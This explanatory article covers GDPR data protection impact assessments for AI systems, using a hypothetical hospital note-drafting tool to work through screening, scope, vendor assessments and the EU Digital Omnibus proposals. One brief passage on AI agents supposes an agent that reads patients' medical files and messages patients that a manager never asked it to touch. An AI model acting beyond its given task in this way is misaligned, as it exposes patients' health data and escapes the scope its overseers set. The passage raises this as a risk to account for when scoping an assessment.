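# Data protection impact assessments for AI systems under the GDPR: requirements, timelines and causes of delay

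## What a data protection impact assessment is and who takes part

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written risk assessment that an organisation must complete before it uses information about people in a way likely to put their rights at high risk. The duty comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal information, which has applied since May 2018. National regulators enforce the GDPR and agree common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) describes the DPIA as a process for setting out how an organisation will use personal data, checking that the use is necessary and appropriate, and reducing the risks to individuals. A DPIA does not cover risks to the organisation's own budget or reputation.

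### The people and organisations involved

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group with 3,000 staff in an EU member state wants a tool that records consultations and uses AI to draft the clinical notes. A vendor sells the tool and hosts it partly in the United States. The GDPR would give each organisation a definite role.

Article 4 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), as consolidated on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recorded consultation contains a lot of personal data, including the patient's voice, name and symptoms, the doctor's voice, and perhaps a remark about the patient's brother. The recording can still be personal data after the names are deleted, because the definition also covers people who can be identified indirectly. Processing means doing almost anything with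 the data, from recording and storing it to reading and erasing it. Much of what the tool would handle is also health data, one of the special categories that Article 9 forbids processing unless a listed exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent.

The hospital group is the controller, because it decides why and how to process the data. The vendor is a processor as long as it handles the recordings on the group's behalf and on its documented instructions. If the vendor rents its American servers from a cloud company, that company is a further processor, and the vendor needs the group's written authorisation to use it. A company's role depends on what it does with the data, whatever the contract says. If the vendor kept the recordings to improve its own products, it would be a controller for that use, because it would be pursuing its own purpose.

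The distinction determines who is responsible for the DPIA. Article 35 puts the duty on the controller, so the hospital group has to produce the assessment even though the vendor knows far more about the tool. Article 28 requires the contract to oblige the vendor to help, within limits set by the nature of the processing and the information the vendor has. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, says in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) that the controller may give the work to someone else, inside or outside the organisation, but remains accountable for it.

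A controller whose core activities include processing health data on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer (DPO), and so must almost every public body. The hospital group therefore needs one. The DPO may be an employee or a contractor, reports to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. The group must seek the DPO's advice on the DPIA but makes the decision itself. Under the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), which accompanies a standard form for DPIAs, the controller should record both the advice and its response. A responsible official, such as the chief executive, then has to approve the finished document.

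Several other people usually contribute. The working party expects input from the department that wants the tool and help from the security and IT staff, and it recommends consulting outside experts where necessary. Under Article 35(9), the controller must also seek the views of data subjects (the people the data is about) or their representatives "where appropriate". In the hospital, the data subjects are mainly patients, but the tool records doctors as well.

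Each member state also has at least one supervisory authority, an independent public regulator such as France's CNIL or Ireland's Data Protection Commission. These authorities do not routinely receive DPIAs. The hospital group would have to send its assessment only if the authority asked for it, or if a high risk remained after safeguards, in which case the group would have to consult the authority before starting.

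### Where personal data enters an AI system

The note-drafting tool is a machine-learning system. Its makers adjusted a model, in effect a very large set of numbers, until it performed well on examples, rather than writing rules for composing a clinical note. Personal data can enter such a system at several points, some of which the customer can easily miss.

| Where | What it could hold in the hospital example |
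|---|---|
| Training data | Consultations, notes or web pages about real people, from which the model learned before the hospital group ever saw it |
| Prompts and inputs | The recording of the consultation, and anything the tool draws from the patient's file |
| Outputs | The draft note, including any mistakes in it about the patient |
| Logs | Stored transcripts, error reports and a trail of which doctor used the tool and when |
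| The model itself | Fragments of training data that the model has memorised and could reproduce |

The last row is the least settled. Models can memorise passages from their training data, and someone with the right prompt may be able to extract them, even though a model contains no list of patients. Whether a particular model holds personal data depends on how it was built and how likely such extraction is.

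Training is part of an AI system's development phase, while the daily recording and drafting are part of its deployment phase. The hospital group controls deployment and may know little about development. That would change if the vendor later trained its models on the group's recordings, because data collected during deployment would then be used for development.

General DPIA forms do not always cover these points. The EDPB explainer has the controller trace the data from collection to deletion and list the assets that handle it, such as models and application programming interfaces (the connections through which programs exchange data). It has no separate heading for training data, so a hospital using it would have to remember to ask about that. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form from DPD en xarxa, has one heading for describing the AI system and another for the lawfulness of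 training on personal data. It combines the DPIA with the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that the EU's AI Act requires of some users of high-risk systems.

### What Article 35 requires

The duty applies where processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, particularly when it uses new technologies. Processing health data on a large scale is one of three cases that the article names outright. The GDPR does not formally define a DPIA, but Article 35(7) sets its minimum contents:

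1. a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, including, where relevant, the legitimate interest that the controller is pursuing;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate in relation to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects;
4. the measures planned to address those risks, including safeguards, security measures and mechanisms to protect personal data and demonstrate compliance with the GDPR, taking into account the rights and legitimate interests of data subjects and other people concerned.

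For the hospital group, the first item means tracing a recording from the microphone through the American servers to the patient's file. For the second, the group has to explain why it needs to record the consultation when a doctor could dictate a summary afterwards. The third covers events such as a leaked transcript or a wrong dose in a draft that nobody corrects. The fourth might include a rule that doctors check every draft and a short deadline for deleting the audio.

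The Article 29 Working Party takes "rights and freedoms" to mean mainly privacy and data protection, but also freedom of speech, freedom of movement, protection from discrimination and other rights. If the tool transcribed patients with a foreign accent less accurately than others, the DPIA would have to address that even if no data leaked.

The assessment has to come before the processing. Recording is itself processing, so it would be too late to start the assessment once a pilot with real patients has begun. The working party wants controllers to start as early in the design as practicable, even while some details are unknown, and does not accept the prospect of later updates as a reason for delay. In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), likewise wants DPOs in AI projects from the earliest stages,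 so that their opinion does not come as a surprise "at the eleventh hour".

A controller that breaches Article 35 risks a fine of up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore matters only to businesses with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum fine applies whether the controller fails to carry out a DPIA or carries it out incorrectly. If the hospital group is a public body, whether it can be fined depends on national law under Article 83(7). Processing health data without a valid exception under Article 9 is a more serious breach, with a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of turnover.

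### Where the DPIA came from

Organisations assessed the privacy risks of their projects long before the GDPR. Privacy impact assessments (PIAs) were already well established in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, as Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) note in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. Some practitioners still call a DPIA a PIA.

Under the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, organisations had to notify regulators of most processing, and regulators checked risky processing in advance. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), a short history for the advertising trade, describes how this changed. In 2011 the working party endorsed a privacy impact assessment framework for radio-frequency identification tags, small chips that let a scanner identify goods at a distance. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and the EU adopted it in April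 2016. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and ended the general duty to notify. Controllers now had to assess the risk themselves and keep the evidence, and they needed to approach the regulator only in the hardest cases.

The working party wrote its guidelines, which practitioners often call WP248, while organisations were preparing for that date. It adopted a first version in April 2017 and the final one that October, and the EDPB endorsed them on its first day. They remain the basic EU guidance, and the EDPB's explainer of March 2026 still refers controllers to them. Their examples of new technology are dated, and include access control by fingerprint and face recognition, and the "Internet of Things". They contain nothing specific to a system that writes text about a patient, so a controller assessing such a system has to combine them with later guidance on AI.

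There is also no compulsory form for a DPIA. The EDPB put its template out for public consultation until 9 June 2026. National authorities are then to adopt it as their only standard or align their own templates with it, but the EDPB lets organisations use another form and any method they prefer. Wairimu and colleagues interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025 and found that few kept to an established method. Many organisations had adapted the assessment to their own procedures. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts, so the study cannot show how common this is overall, but it suggests that two DPIAs of the same tool may look quite different.

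### The same duty in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the DPIA when it left the EU. As of July 2026, Article 35 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) matched the EU text word for word in its first paragraph and in the four things a DPIA must contain. The differences are minor. *Amendments of the UK GDPR*, a schedule to the Brexit legislation, replaced the supervisory authority with the Information Commissioner, removed the procedure for coordinating with EU regulators and reworded an exemption for processing that a broader impact assessment has already covered.

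A previous UK government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have turned the DPIA into an "assessment of high risk processing", as a marked-up version of the law from the UK Parliament shows. That bill fell when the government called the 2024 general election. According to Wilkins (2025), its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, left out the plan to remove DPIAs. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2024), which reviews the government's estimates of what new rules will cost, also listed the reforms on high-risk processing among the dropped measures.

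The successor became law in June 2025 as the Data (Use and Access) Act, and all its data protection provisions were in force a year later, according to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025, updated June 2026). The government's own guide, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lists nine key changes, and DPIAs are not among them. The guide is not a complete list, but the text of Article 35 also suggests that the Act left DPIA requirements unchanged, since every amendment marked in it matches one from the Brexit schedule. The Act's most relevant change for AI gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions by purely automated means, provided that people can challenge the decision and have a human review it.

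A British hospital buying the same tool would therefore write much the same document. It would follow the ICO's guidance because EDPB guidelines are no longer binding under UK law. The ICO still considers those guidelines helpful on some issues.

### The order of the stages

The hospital group begins with screening, a short check of whether the law requires a full DPIA. It then decides what the assessment will cover, describes the system and justifies the use of personal data. Next it scores the risks and chooses safeguards, using evidence from the vendor and a security review of the tool. The DPO gives advice, patients or their representatives may comment, and management decides whether to go ahead. If a high risk remains, management consults the supervisory authority before deciding. Once the tool is in use, the group reviews the assessment whenever the risk changes. The order of the stages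 is not strict, because the Article 29 Working Party expects a team to return to each one several times before it can finish.

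## Deciding whether an AI system needs an assessment

Screening determines whether the planned processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The hospital group must first check whether the tool handles personal data, because the GDPR applies only to personal data. It then checks the processing against the three situations in which Article 35(3) always requires a DPIA, and against the further situations listed by national supervisory authorities. If the answer is still unclear, the group can use the nine criteria in the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines.

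Many uses of AI are harder to judge than recording a medical consultation. For example, suppose the same hospital group wants a program that sorts staff requests for IT help and sends each one to the right team. The program reads the sender's name, work email address and description of the fault. It uses a simple statistical method that spam filters have used for decades.

### The three cases in Article 35(3)

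A controller must always carry out a DPIA before any of the following:

1. a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
2. large-scale processing of special category data, or of data about criminal convictions and offences;
3. large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

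An online lender that scores applicants by computer and rejects those with low scores would need a DPIA because of those automated decisions. A city that watches its streets with face-recognition cameras would need one because of the monitoring.

The note-drafting tool handles health data, so it needs a DPIA if it does so on a large scale. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold, but the working party suggests considering the number of people affected, the amount of data, and the duration and geographic extent of the processing. Under Recital 91, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, an individual doctor's processing of patient data should not count as large-scale, so a doctor working alone might use the same tool without meeting this test. A hospital group that records consultations at several sites for years could not rely on that recital, so it needs a DPIA and could end the screening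 here.

The program that sorts IT requests fits none of the three cases in Article 35(3). It may still need an assessment, because those cases are only examples of high-risk processing.

### National lists

Article 35(4) requires every supervisory authority to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA. Article 35(5) allows authorities to publish a list of the kinds that do not. A controller therefore has to check the lists for each country where it operates.

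The lists vary a good deal. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) describes their earlier comparison of the GDPR, the EU guidelines and the lists of all 30 authorities in the European Economic Area, which found 94 distinct conditions that can make a DPIA necessary. Because the lists differ, an organisation may need a DPIA for an activity in one country but not in another, unless the GDPR itself or the common guidelines settle the point. For this reason alone, customers in different European countries may reach different answers about the same AI product.

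The CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024) notes that several kinds of processing on the French list may rely on AI, such as those involving profiling or automated decision-making. An organisation that does any of these in France must always carry out a DPIA.

### The nine criteria

The working party's nine criteria are meant for processing that neither Article 35(3) nor a national list clearly covers. The table shows how they apply to both of the hospital group's tools.

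| Criterion | Note-drafting tool | IT-request sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people, including profiling and prediction | No, unless it also suggests diagnoses or rates patients' risks | No, it sorts messages |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No, as long as doctors really do check the drafts | No |
| Systematic monitoring | Possibly, if managers use the logs to watch doctors | No, unless managers use it to track staff |
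| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes, health data | Not normally |
| Large scale | Yes | Probably not |
| Matching or combining datasets in ways people would not expect | Probably not, if it draws only on the patient's own file | No |
| Vulnerable people | Yes, patients | Yes, because staff depend on their employer |
| Innovative use of technology | Yes | No, the method is old |
| Processing that stops people from exercising a right or using a service | No, if patients can refuse the recording and still see the doctor | No |

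The working party counts employees as vulnerable because they may find it hard to refuse or object to what their employer does with their data. Almost any tool that handles staff data therefore already meets one criterion.

The CNIL tells controllers to presume that they need a DPIA if the processing meets at least two of the criteria. The note-drafting tool clearly meets four, which confirms the result under Article 35(3). The IT-request sorter meets one, so the presumption does not apply.

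The CNIL allows exceptions to the count in both directions. A controller whose processing meets fewer than two criteria must still carry out a DPIA if there are significant risks, for example from misuse of the data, a breach or discrimination. A controller whose processing meets several criteria can go without one if it can establish "with sufficient certainty" that people face no high risk. The working party takes a similar view and adds that a controller in doubt should carry out a DPIA. A controller that falls under Article 35(3) must carry one out regardless, because the law itself imposes the duty, so the hospital group could not avoid a DPIA for the note-drafting tool by arguing that its safeguards are excellent.

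Several answers in the table also depend on decisions the group has not yet made. If managers later used the sorter's records to find out which employees ask for help most often, they would be using it to monitor and perhaps score staff. The sorter would then meet two or three criteria instead of one, even though the software would be the same.

### How much the use of AI counts

Only one of the nine criteria concerns the technology itself, and regulators disagree about when AI meets it. In a chapter it last updated in March 2023, the ICO says that using AI will involve high-risk processing "in the vast majority of cases" and so require a DPIA. It still wants controllers to judge each case, and it accepts that some uses of AI are not high-risk. It also recommends a DPIA as good practice for any major project that uses personal data, even when the law does not require one.

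AI projects often involve new technology, data matching, tracking of people's location or behaviour, or "invisible processing", in which people do not know that an organisation is using their data. The ICO says that such a project needs a DPIA if it also involves, for example, scoring people, systematic monitoring or large-scale processing.

The CNIL's guidance of June 2024 treats only some AI systems as innovative. It excludes systems that use techniques which researchers have validated over several years and organisations have tested in real conditions. Systems that use newer techniques, such as deep learning, meet the criterion if experts still understand their risks poorly. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple calculations, and it underlies modern speech recognition and the language models that write text. The CNIL judges novelty by the general state of technical knowledge,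 so a tool can be new to a hospital without being innovative in this sense.

One of the CNIL's illustrations is close to the running example. In it, a research project uses large volumes of data, including audio transcripts, to develop language-processing tools for clinical use. The CNIL says this can be an innovative use, especially because the results are uncertain.

It is not always clear whether a technique still counts as new. Speech recognition had relied on deep learning for about a decade when the CNIL published its guidance, so a vendor could argue that its transcription software is now proven. That argument would be harder to make for a language model that turns the transcript into a clinical note. The CNIL doesn't say how many years it takes for a technique to stop being new, so the answer for a given tool can change over time.

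The CNIL also has firmer rules for two kinds of system:

- It presumes that developers need a DPIA for every system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, if developing or using the system involves personal data.
- It requires a DPIA for developing a general-purpose AI system or a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks), if the work involves personal data. The reason is that nobody can list all the later uses in advance.

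Pandit and Rintamäki's earlier work supports the presumption for high-risk systems. They examined the 25 high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and border control. They concluded that a DPIA is necessary for 22 and could be necessary for the other three, depending on the circumstances. But the CNIL points out that some systems outside the AI Act's high-risk class still put personal data at risk and need a DPIA. A vendor's statement that its tool is "not high-risk under the AI Act" therefore does not establish that the hospital group can skip the assessment.

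The two regulators agree about the note-drafting tool, but their approaches differ for smaller tools that use older methods, such as the IT-request sorter. A hospital following the CNIL's approach would count one criterion, find no sign of significant risk and conclude that the sorter needs no DPIA. A hospital following the ICO's approach would start by expecting an AI tool to need a DPIA and would have to explain why the sorter is an exception. It probably could, since the sorter involves none of the combinations that concern the ICO.

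Suppose the supplier replaces the sorter's old statistical method with a large language model, but the purpose and data stay the same. Under the CNIL's approach, the sorter may now count as an innovative use, which would bring the total to two criteria and create a presumption in favour of a DPIA. Under the ICO's approach, the starting point does not change, because the sorter was already an AI system.

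Each approach has a weakness. The ICO wrote its guidance when AI adoption was "still in its initial stages", and software companies have since built AI into ordinary email, search and word-processing programs. Anyone who took the ICO's phrase "the vast majority of cases" literally would now be writing DPIAs for many minor features. The CNIL's approach avoids that, but it requires the person doing the screening to know which technique a product uses and how well researchers understand it. A hospital administrator may not know this without the vendor's help.

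The CNIL also wrote its guidance mainly for organisations that develop AI, while the ICO's covers those that buy and use it as well. A French hospital that buys an AI tool would therefore have to adapt the CNIL's reasoning. Even if the vendor has done a DPIA for the development phase, the hospital must check whether it needs one for deployment.

### Recording a decision not to do a DPIA

A controller that decides against a DPIA must be able to show why, because the GDPR's accountability principle requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The ICO says the controller must document how it concluded that a use of AI is not high-risk. The working party asks for the same where processing meets the criteria but the controller still thinks the risk is low, and wants the record to include the DPO's views.

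Neither regulator prescribes a form for this record. For the IT-request sorter, one page would probably do. It could describe what the program reads and who can see the results, go through the nine criteria with a reason for each answer, and give the DPO's opinion and the date. It should also state the facts the decision depends on: the program uses an established method, managers do not use it to assess staff, and the supplier does not keep the messages. If one of these changes, the group will know to screen the tool again. If the record said only "low risk, no DPIA needed", neither the group nor a regulator could check the decision.

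### How screening goes wrong

Practitioners interviewed for a 2025 study by Wairimu and colleagues described two ways screening fails. Sometimes the organisation asks broad yes/no questions, which let a project team answer that it uses no personal data. In other cases, the person filling in the form does not understand the system and gets the answers wrong.

The first problem could arise if a form for the note-drafting tool included the question "Does the system process personal data?" The project manager might tick "no" because the vendor has promised to remove patients' names from the transcripts. But a patient's voice and medical history can identify them without a name, and the tool has to record the names before it can remove them. If the form ends there, the project proceeds without a DPIA and the DPO may never hear of it.

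Factual questions are harder to answer wrongly. The form could include questions about what the microphone will pick up, where the recording goes, who can listen to it and when the vendor deletes it. The project manager can answer these without knowing the legal definition of personal data, and someone with legal training can then decide what the answers mean. For the IT-request sorter, asking what people typically write in their messages might reveal that some employees mention a medical condition when they request a special keyboard. One or two such messages would not make the sorter high-risk, but they would be a good reason to limit who can read the requests and how long the group keeps them.

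The second problem is more likely with AI than with older software, because personal data can be in places that users never see. An assessor might write that the note-drafting tool stores nothing because the vendor deletes the audio after an hour, but the vendor may still keep the transcripts in its error logs for months. The assessor might also write that the tool makes no automated decisions, without knowing that it ranks urgent cases for follow-up. Even a careful reader would not spot either mistake, because the form would look complete and consistent.

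The ICO says that controllers cannot delegate the data protection issues an AI system raises to data scientists or engineering teams, and that senior managers, including DPOs, share responsibility for them. The simplest approach is for someone who knows the system and someone who knows the law to do the screening together. The extra hour is easy to justify because wrongly skipping a DPIA is more serious than doing an unnecessary one. A group that does an unnecessary DPIA will probably notice the mistake, but if it wrongly decides against one, nobody is due to look at the question again.

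### The plan for EU-wide lists

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the national lists with common EU ones as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The general duty in Article 35(1) and the three compulsory cases in Article 35(3) would stay the same. Changes to paragraphs 4 to 6 would create one EU list of processing that needs a DPIA, another of processing that does not, and a common template and method for the assessment.

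The main dispute over these paragraphs is about who should have the final say. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a 22 June draft of the member state governments' negotiating position, would transfer power from the Commission to the EDPB.

| | Current law | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
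| Who decides the lists | Each national authority | The EDPB drafts them; the Commission can change them and adopts them | The EDPB |
| List of processing that needs no DPIA | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Common template and method | Not in the GDPR | The EDPB drafts them; the Commission can change them and adopts them | The EDPB publishes them; the Commission may adopt the template as the EDPB wrote it |
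| When the national lists lapse | Does not apply | When the Commission adopts the EU lists | When the EDPB publishes the EU lists |

In both versions, the EDPB would have nine months from the date the new rules apply to produce the documents and would have to review them at least every three years. The EDPB has already drafted a template under the present law, but it cannot replace the national lists with its own.

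The hospital group would still need a DPIA for the note-drafting tool, because Article 35(3) would not change. Common lists would matter more for tools like the IT-request sorter. If the EU list of exempt processing covered simple internal office tools, the group would know that the sorter needs no DPIA in any member state. But a list that the EDPB revises every three years could fall behind the technology, and controllers would still have to decide for themselves whether processing it did not mention needs a DPIA.

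The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. They objected to a proposed change to Article 4 that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they were concerned about its effect on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

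That change would have affected the first step of screening. Under the Commission's wording, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the people concerned. An AI developer that received coded patient records without the key could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, and so never considered whether a DPIA was needed. The Council decided to keep the existing definition and add an article on pseudonymisation instead. Under the June draft of that article, coded data may be unidentifiable for some recipients, but processors cannot rely on this. The vendor of the note-drafting tool therefore could not make that argument while working on the hospital group's instructions.

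Civil society groups have criticised the whole package. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the first Council compromise but still called for the EU to reject the proposal. Its table of objections goes through the Commission's GDPR amendments one by one (EDRi, 2026). EDRi argues that the current definition of personal data works, and that a test based on what each controller can do would miss people who become identifiable when someone links several datasets.

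EDRi also opposes a proposed exemption from the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data. The exemption would apply to some controllers with simple, limited relationships with their customers, but not where the processing is likely to be high-risk under Article 35. If it became law, a controller that wrongly classed its processing as low-risk when screening might also wrongly leave people uninformed.

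The Council had planned to agree its position at the end of June, but took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT. Ambassadors again failed to agree on 7 October. They reached agreement on 21 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The text changed further in those four months, so the June draft indicates the Council's view of Article 35 but may not match the agreed wording.

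The European Parliament must now adopt its own position before negotiations can start. Rijo reported on 25 October that it had not done so and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. On 17 November, a report in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a collection of articles on the subject by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as plans. National leaders had asked in March for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely for this one. In December 2026 the hospital group therefore still has to screen its tools under the existing Article 35 and its own country's lists.

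## Deciding what one assessment covers

When screening shows that the hospital group needs a DPIA, the group must decide what the assessment will cover. Article 35 requires the controller to judge processing operations against their purposes, whereas organisations usually buy products. The difference hardly matters for the note-drafting tool, which does one job, but matters a good deal for software with many uses.

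Suppose the group also pays for a general AI assistant in its office software. A receptionist uses it to reword a letter about parking, a personnel officer to summarise complaints about a nurse, and a doctor to shorten a referral. Although the group has bought one product under one contract, they are processing different data about different people for different purposes. Anyone writing a single DPIA for the assistant would be unable to assess necessity, because there is no single purpose for which the processing could be necessary.

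### The tool, a group of uses or a single use

Article 35(1) allows one assessment to cover a set of similar processing operations that present similar high risks. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines explain that the operations should be similar in nature, scope, context, purpose and risk. In one of their examples, a railway operator covers video surveillance in all its stations with a single DPIA, because the cameras do much the same thing for the same reason at each station. The hospital's office assistant is the same software in every department, but most other aspects of its use vary.

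A controller's DPIA could therefore cover the whole tool, a group of similar uses or one use. The table shows what each choice would mean for the office assistant.

| Unit | What it is likely to miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Differences between uses, such as a parking letter and a complaint about a nurse | Little to write, but the group must either keep the safeguards vague or apply those for the riskiest use to everyone |
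| A group of similar uses | Uses that gradually go beyond the group's limits | Someone has to set the limits, explain them to staff and check that people keep to them |
| A single use | Effects of all the uses together, such as one log that holds every department's requests | The most paperwork, much of it repeating the same facts about the product |

*How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively*, a November 2026 article by Kadlecová and František Nonnemann for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends the middle option. It calls each group an AI scenario, a predefined set of activities with similar characteristics and risks, under common rules. Its example is general administrative support, which could include drafting, summarising, translating and searching for information. Staff would not need separate approval for each task if they stayed within the scenario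 and used no special category data or other sensitive data. Anything outside the scenario would need an individual assessment.

Assessing scenarios instead of individual uses could save a lot of time. Suppose the hospital's staff had 60 different uses for the assistant and each assessment took three working days. Assessing every use would take 180 working days, while assessing five scenarios would take 30, even if each scenario took twice as long as a single use. These invented figures overstate the difference, because screening would show that many of the 60 uses need no DPIA.

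Kadlecová and Nonnemann write about recording and approving AI use in general, so a scenario must still meet the test in Article 35(1) before a single DPIA can cover it. Their criteria (similar data, similar groups of people and a similar level of risk) are close to that test, but they would also let one scenario cover several "related" purposes. The wider the range of purposes, the harder it is to show that the processing is necessary for each of them.

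Staff can also exceed a scenario's limits without noticing. The receptionist who rewords letters about parking may paste in a letter that mentions a patient's chemotherapy. The task is still "drafting text", but the data falls outside the scenario. A scenario therefore works best when the group can enforce its limits technically, for example by blocking the assistant from opening patient files.

For a product like this, the group could combine the approaches by describing the assistant once, including where the supplier stores requests and for how long, and attaching that description to a short assessment of each high-risk scenario. The CNIL similarly suggests that when an AI system is deployed for several purposes, the controller can adapt one general DPIA to each use.

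### AI agents

The scope of an assessment is harder to set for an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and operating other software. If a manager told an agent to reorganise next week's clinics, it might search the appointment system, read patients' files to see who needs more time and message some of the patients, even though the manager had not specifically asked for any of these operations. A DPIA that listed only the intended use, "scheduling", would miss the reading of medical files.

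For an agent, it makes sense to define the scope by what it can do as well as what the group wants it to do. The group could list the systems the agent can read, the records it can change and the actions that need a person's approval. If the agent has no access to patient files, the DPIA can leave them out.

Regulators are still gathering information on agents. Jameson reports in *Mind the gap* that on 8 October 2026 the UK regulator set out what it expects from developers of generative AI and opened a call for evidence on agentic AI. For now, a controller that deploys an agent has to rely largely on the general rules about purpose and similar operations.

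### Dividing the work between developer and user

For an AI system, the controller also has to decide whether the assessment should cover development as well as use. Under the CNIL's June 2024 guidance, this depends on who controls each phase and how much the developer knows about the later use.

**The developer will also use the system, and knows how it will be used.** Suppose the hospital group built its own note-drafting tool from its own recordings. It would be the controller for both the development and deployment phases. The CNIL recommends one general DPIA for all the processing, which the group would supplement with the risks of each phase. A single assessment makes it easier to see how a decision in development affects patients later. For instance, a tool trained only on recordings from one hospital might make more mistakes with the accents common at another.

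**The developer knows what others will use the system for.** The vendor in the running example is in this position because it sells a product for medical consultations. It can write a model DPIA for its customers, covering risks that are easier to spot during development. The hospital group can start from that document but must still carry out its own DPIA.

When a developer does not clearly know how its AI system will be used, its DPIA can cover only the development phase. For example, a company that makes a general language model cannot tell whether customers will use it to write clinical notes or advertisements. Whoever controls the deployment has to work out whether that phase needs a DPIA too.

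A single product can involve several of these relationships. The vendor may have built its tool on another company's language model. That company knows little about hospitals, the vendor knows about hospitals in general, and only the hospital group knows its own wards. The CNIL expects a developer that builds on someone else's pre-trained model to include it in the risk analysis, for example by using information from the supplier. It also encourages makers of general-purpose models to share or publish their DPIAs, since this can help everyone further along the chain comply, but accepts that they may withhold trade secrets and confidential security details.

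The division does not have to be final when the assessment starts. The CNIL notes that some risks become clear only after on-site calibration. For example, the hospital group might discover during testing with actors that the microphones pick up conversations in the next room. It would then have to add people in that room to the DPIA.

### What a vendor's DPIA can supply

A good model DPIA would save the hospital group a lot of research. The vendor knows which companies host the recordings, how long the tool keeps transcripts by default, what data it was trained on and how often it gets drug names wrong. The group could copy much of this into its own description, after checking that it applies to the version and settings in its contract.

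The vendor cannot supply the rest, because the answers depend on the hospital:

- why the group needs to record consultations at all;
- which Article 9 exception allows the group to process the health data;
- whether doctors have enough time between patients to check the drafts;
- what happens when a patient refuses;
- what the group's DPO and patients think of the plan.

A vendor that rates residual risk as "low" in a model DPIA may never have visited the hospital that will use the product. If doctors there see a patient every eight minutes, they may approve the system's drafts without reading them, and the real risk will be higher. The vendor also wants to sell the product, which is a reason to check its more reassuring statements.

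The working party took the same position in 2017, before most organisations were buying AI tools. In its example, a smart electricity meter manufacturer's DPIA can inform the utility company's DPIA, but the utility must still assess its own use of the meters.

### Umbrella assessments for many organisations

Organisations that buy the same product can also share an assessment. Recital 92 of the GDPR says it can be reasonable and economical for a DPIA to cover more than one project, for example when public bodies plan a common application or several controllers in an industry introduce one. The working party gives the example of towns that set up similar camera systems and carry out one DPIA together. The Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot for education and research is a recent example involving AI.

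An umbrella assessment differs from a vendor's model DPIA mainly in that the customers control the assessment. They decide which questions to ask, and together they can pay for technical tests that no single hospital could afford. They can also negotiate together if the tests find a problem. A vendor might refuse to shorten its log retention period for one hospital group but agree when forty hospitals ask.

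A shared DPIA covers only what the hospitals have in common. If it is based on every hospital deleting audio after a day and one hospital keeps it for a month, that hospital cannot rely on its conclusion about retention. The working party therefore expects controllers to carry out the measures described in a shared DPIA and to justify using a single assessment. In practice, each hospital needs a local supplement that records its own settings, legal basis and decision.

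Hospitals in the same group may also be separate controllers if each is a separate legal entity and decides how to use patient data. The group can still write one DPIA, but the document should name the entities it covers, and someone with authority to act for each entity should approve it.

### Whether the model itself is in scope

Recordings and notes clearly belong in the hospital group's DPIA. It is less clear whether the model does, because it may contain personal data from its training. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) explains how to decide whether a model contains personal data.

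The EDPB rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous because it stores numbers rather than text. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

1. someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
2. someone obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

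The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, including how it selected and cleaned the training data, how it trained the model and how well the model resisted attempts to extract data. A model designed to give out information about people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

Whether the note-drafting model is anonymous affects whose rights the hospital group's DPIA must consider. If the model could reproduce parts of real consultations from its training data, the assessment has to cover those earlier patients, who may never have visited the group's hospitals. If the vendor can show that the model is anonymous, the group can leave the model out. The DPIA must cover the recordings, transcripts and drafts either way, because the group feeds new personal data into the tool every day.

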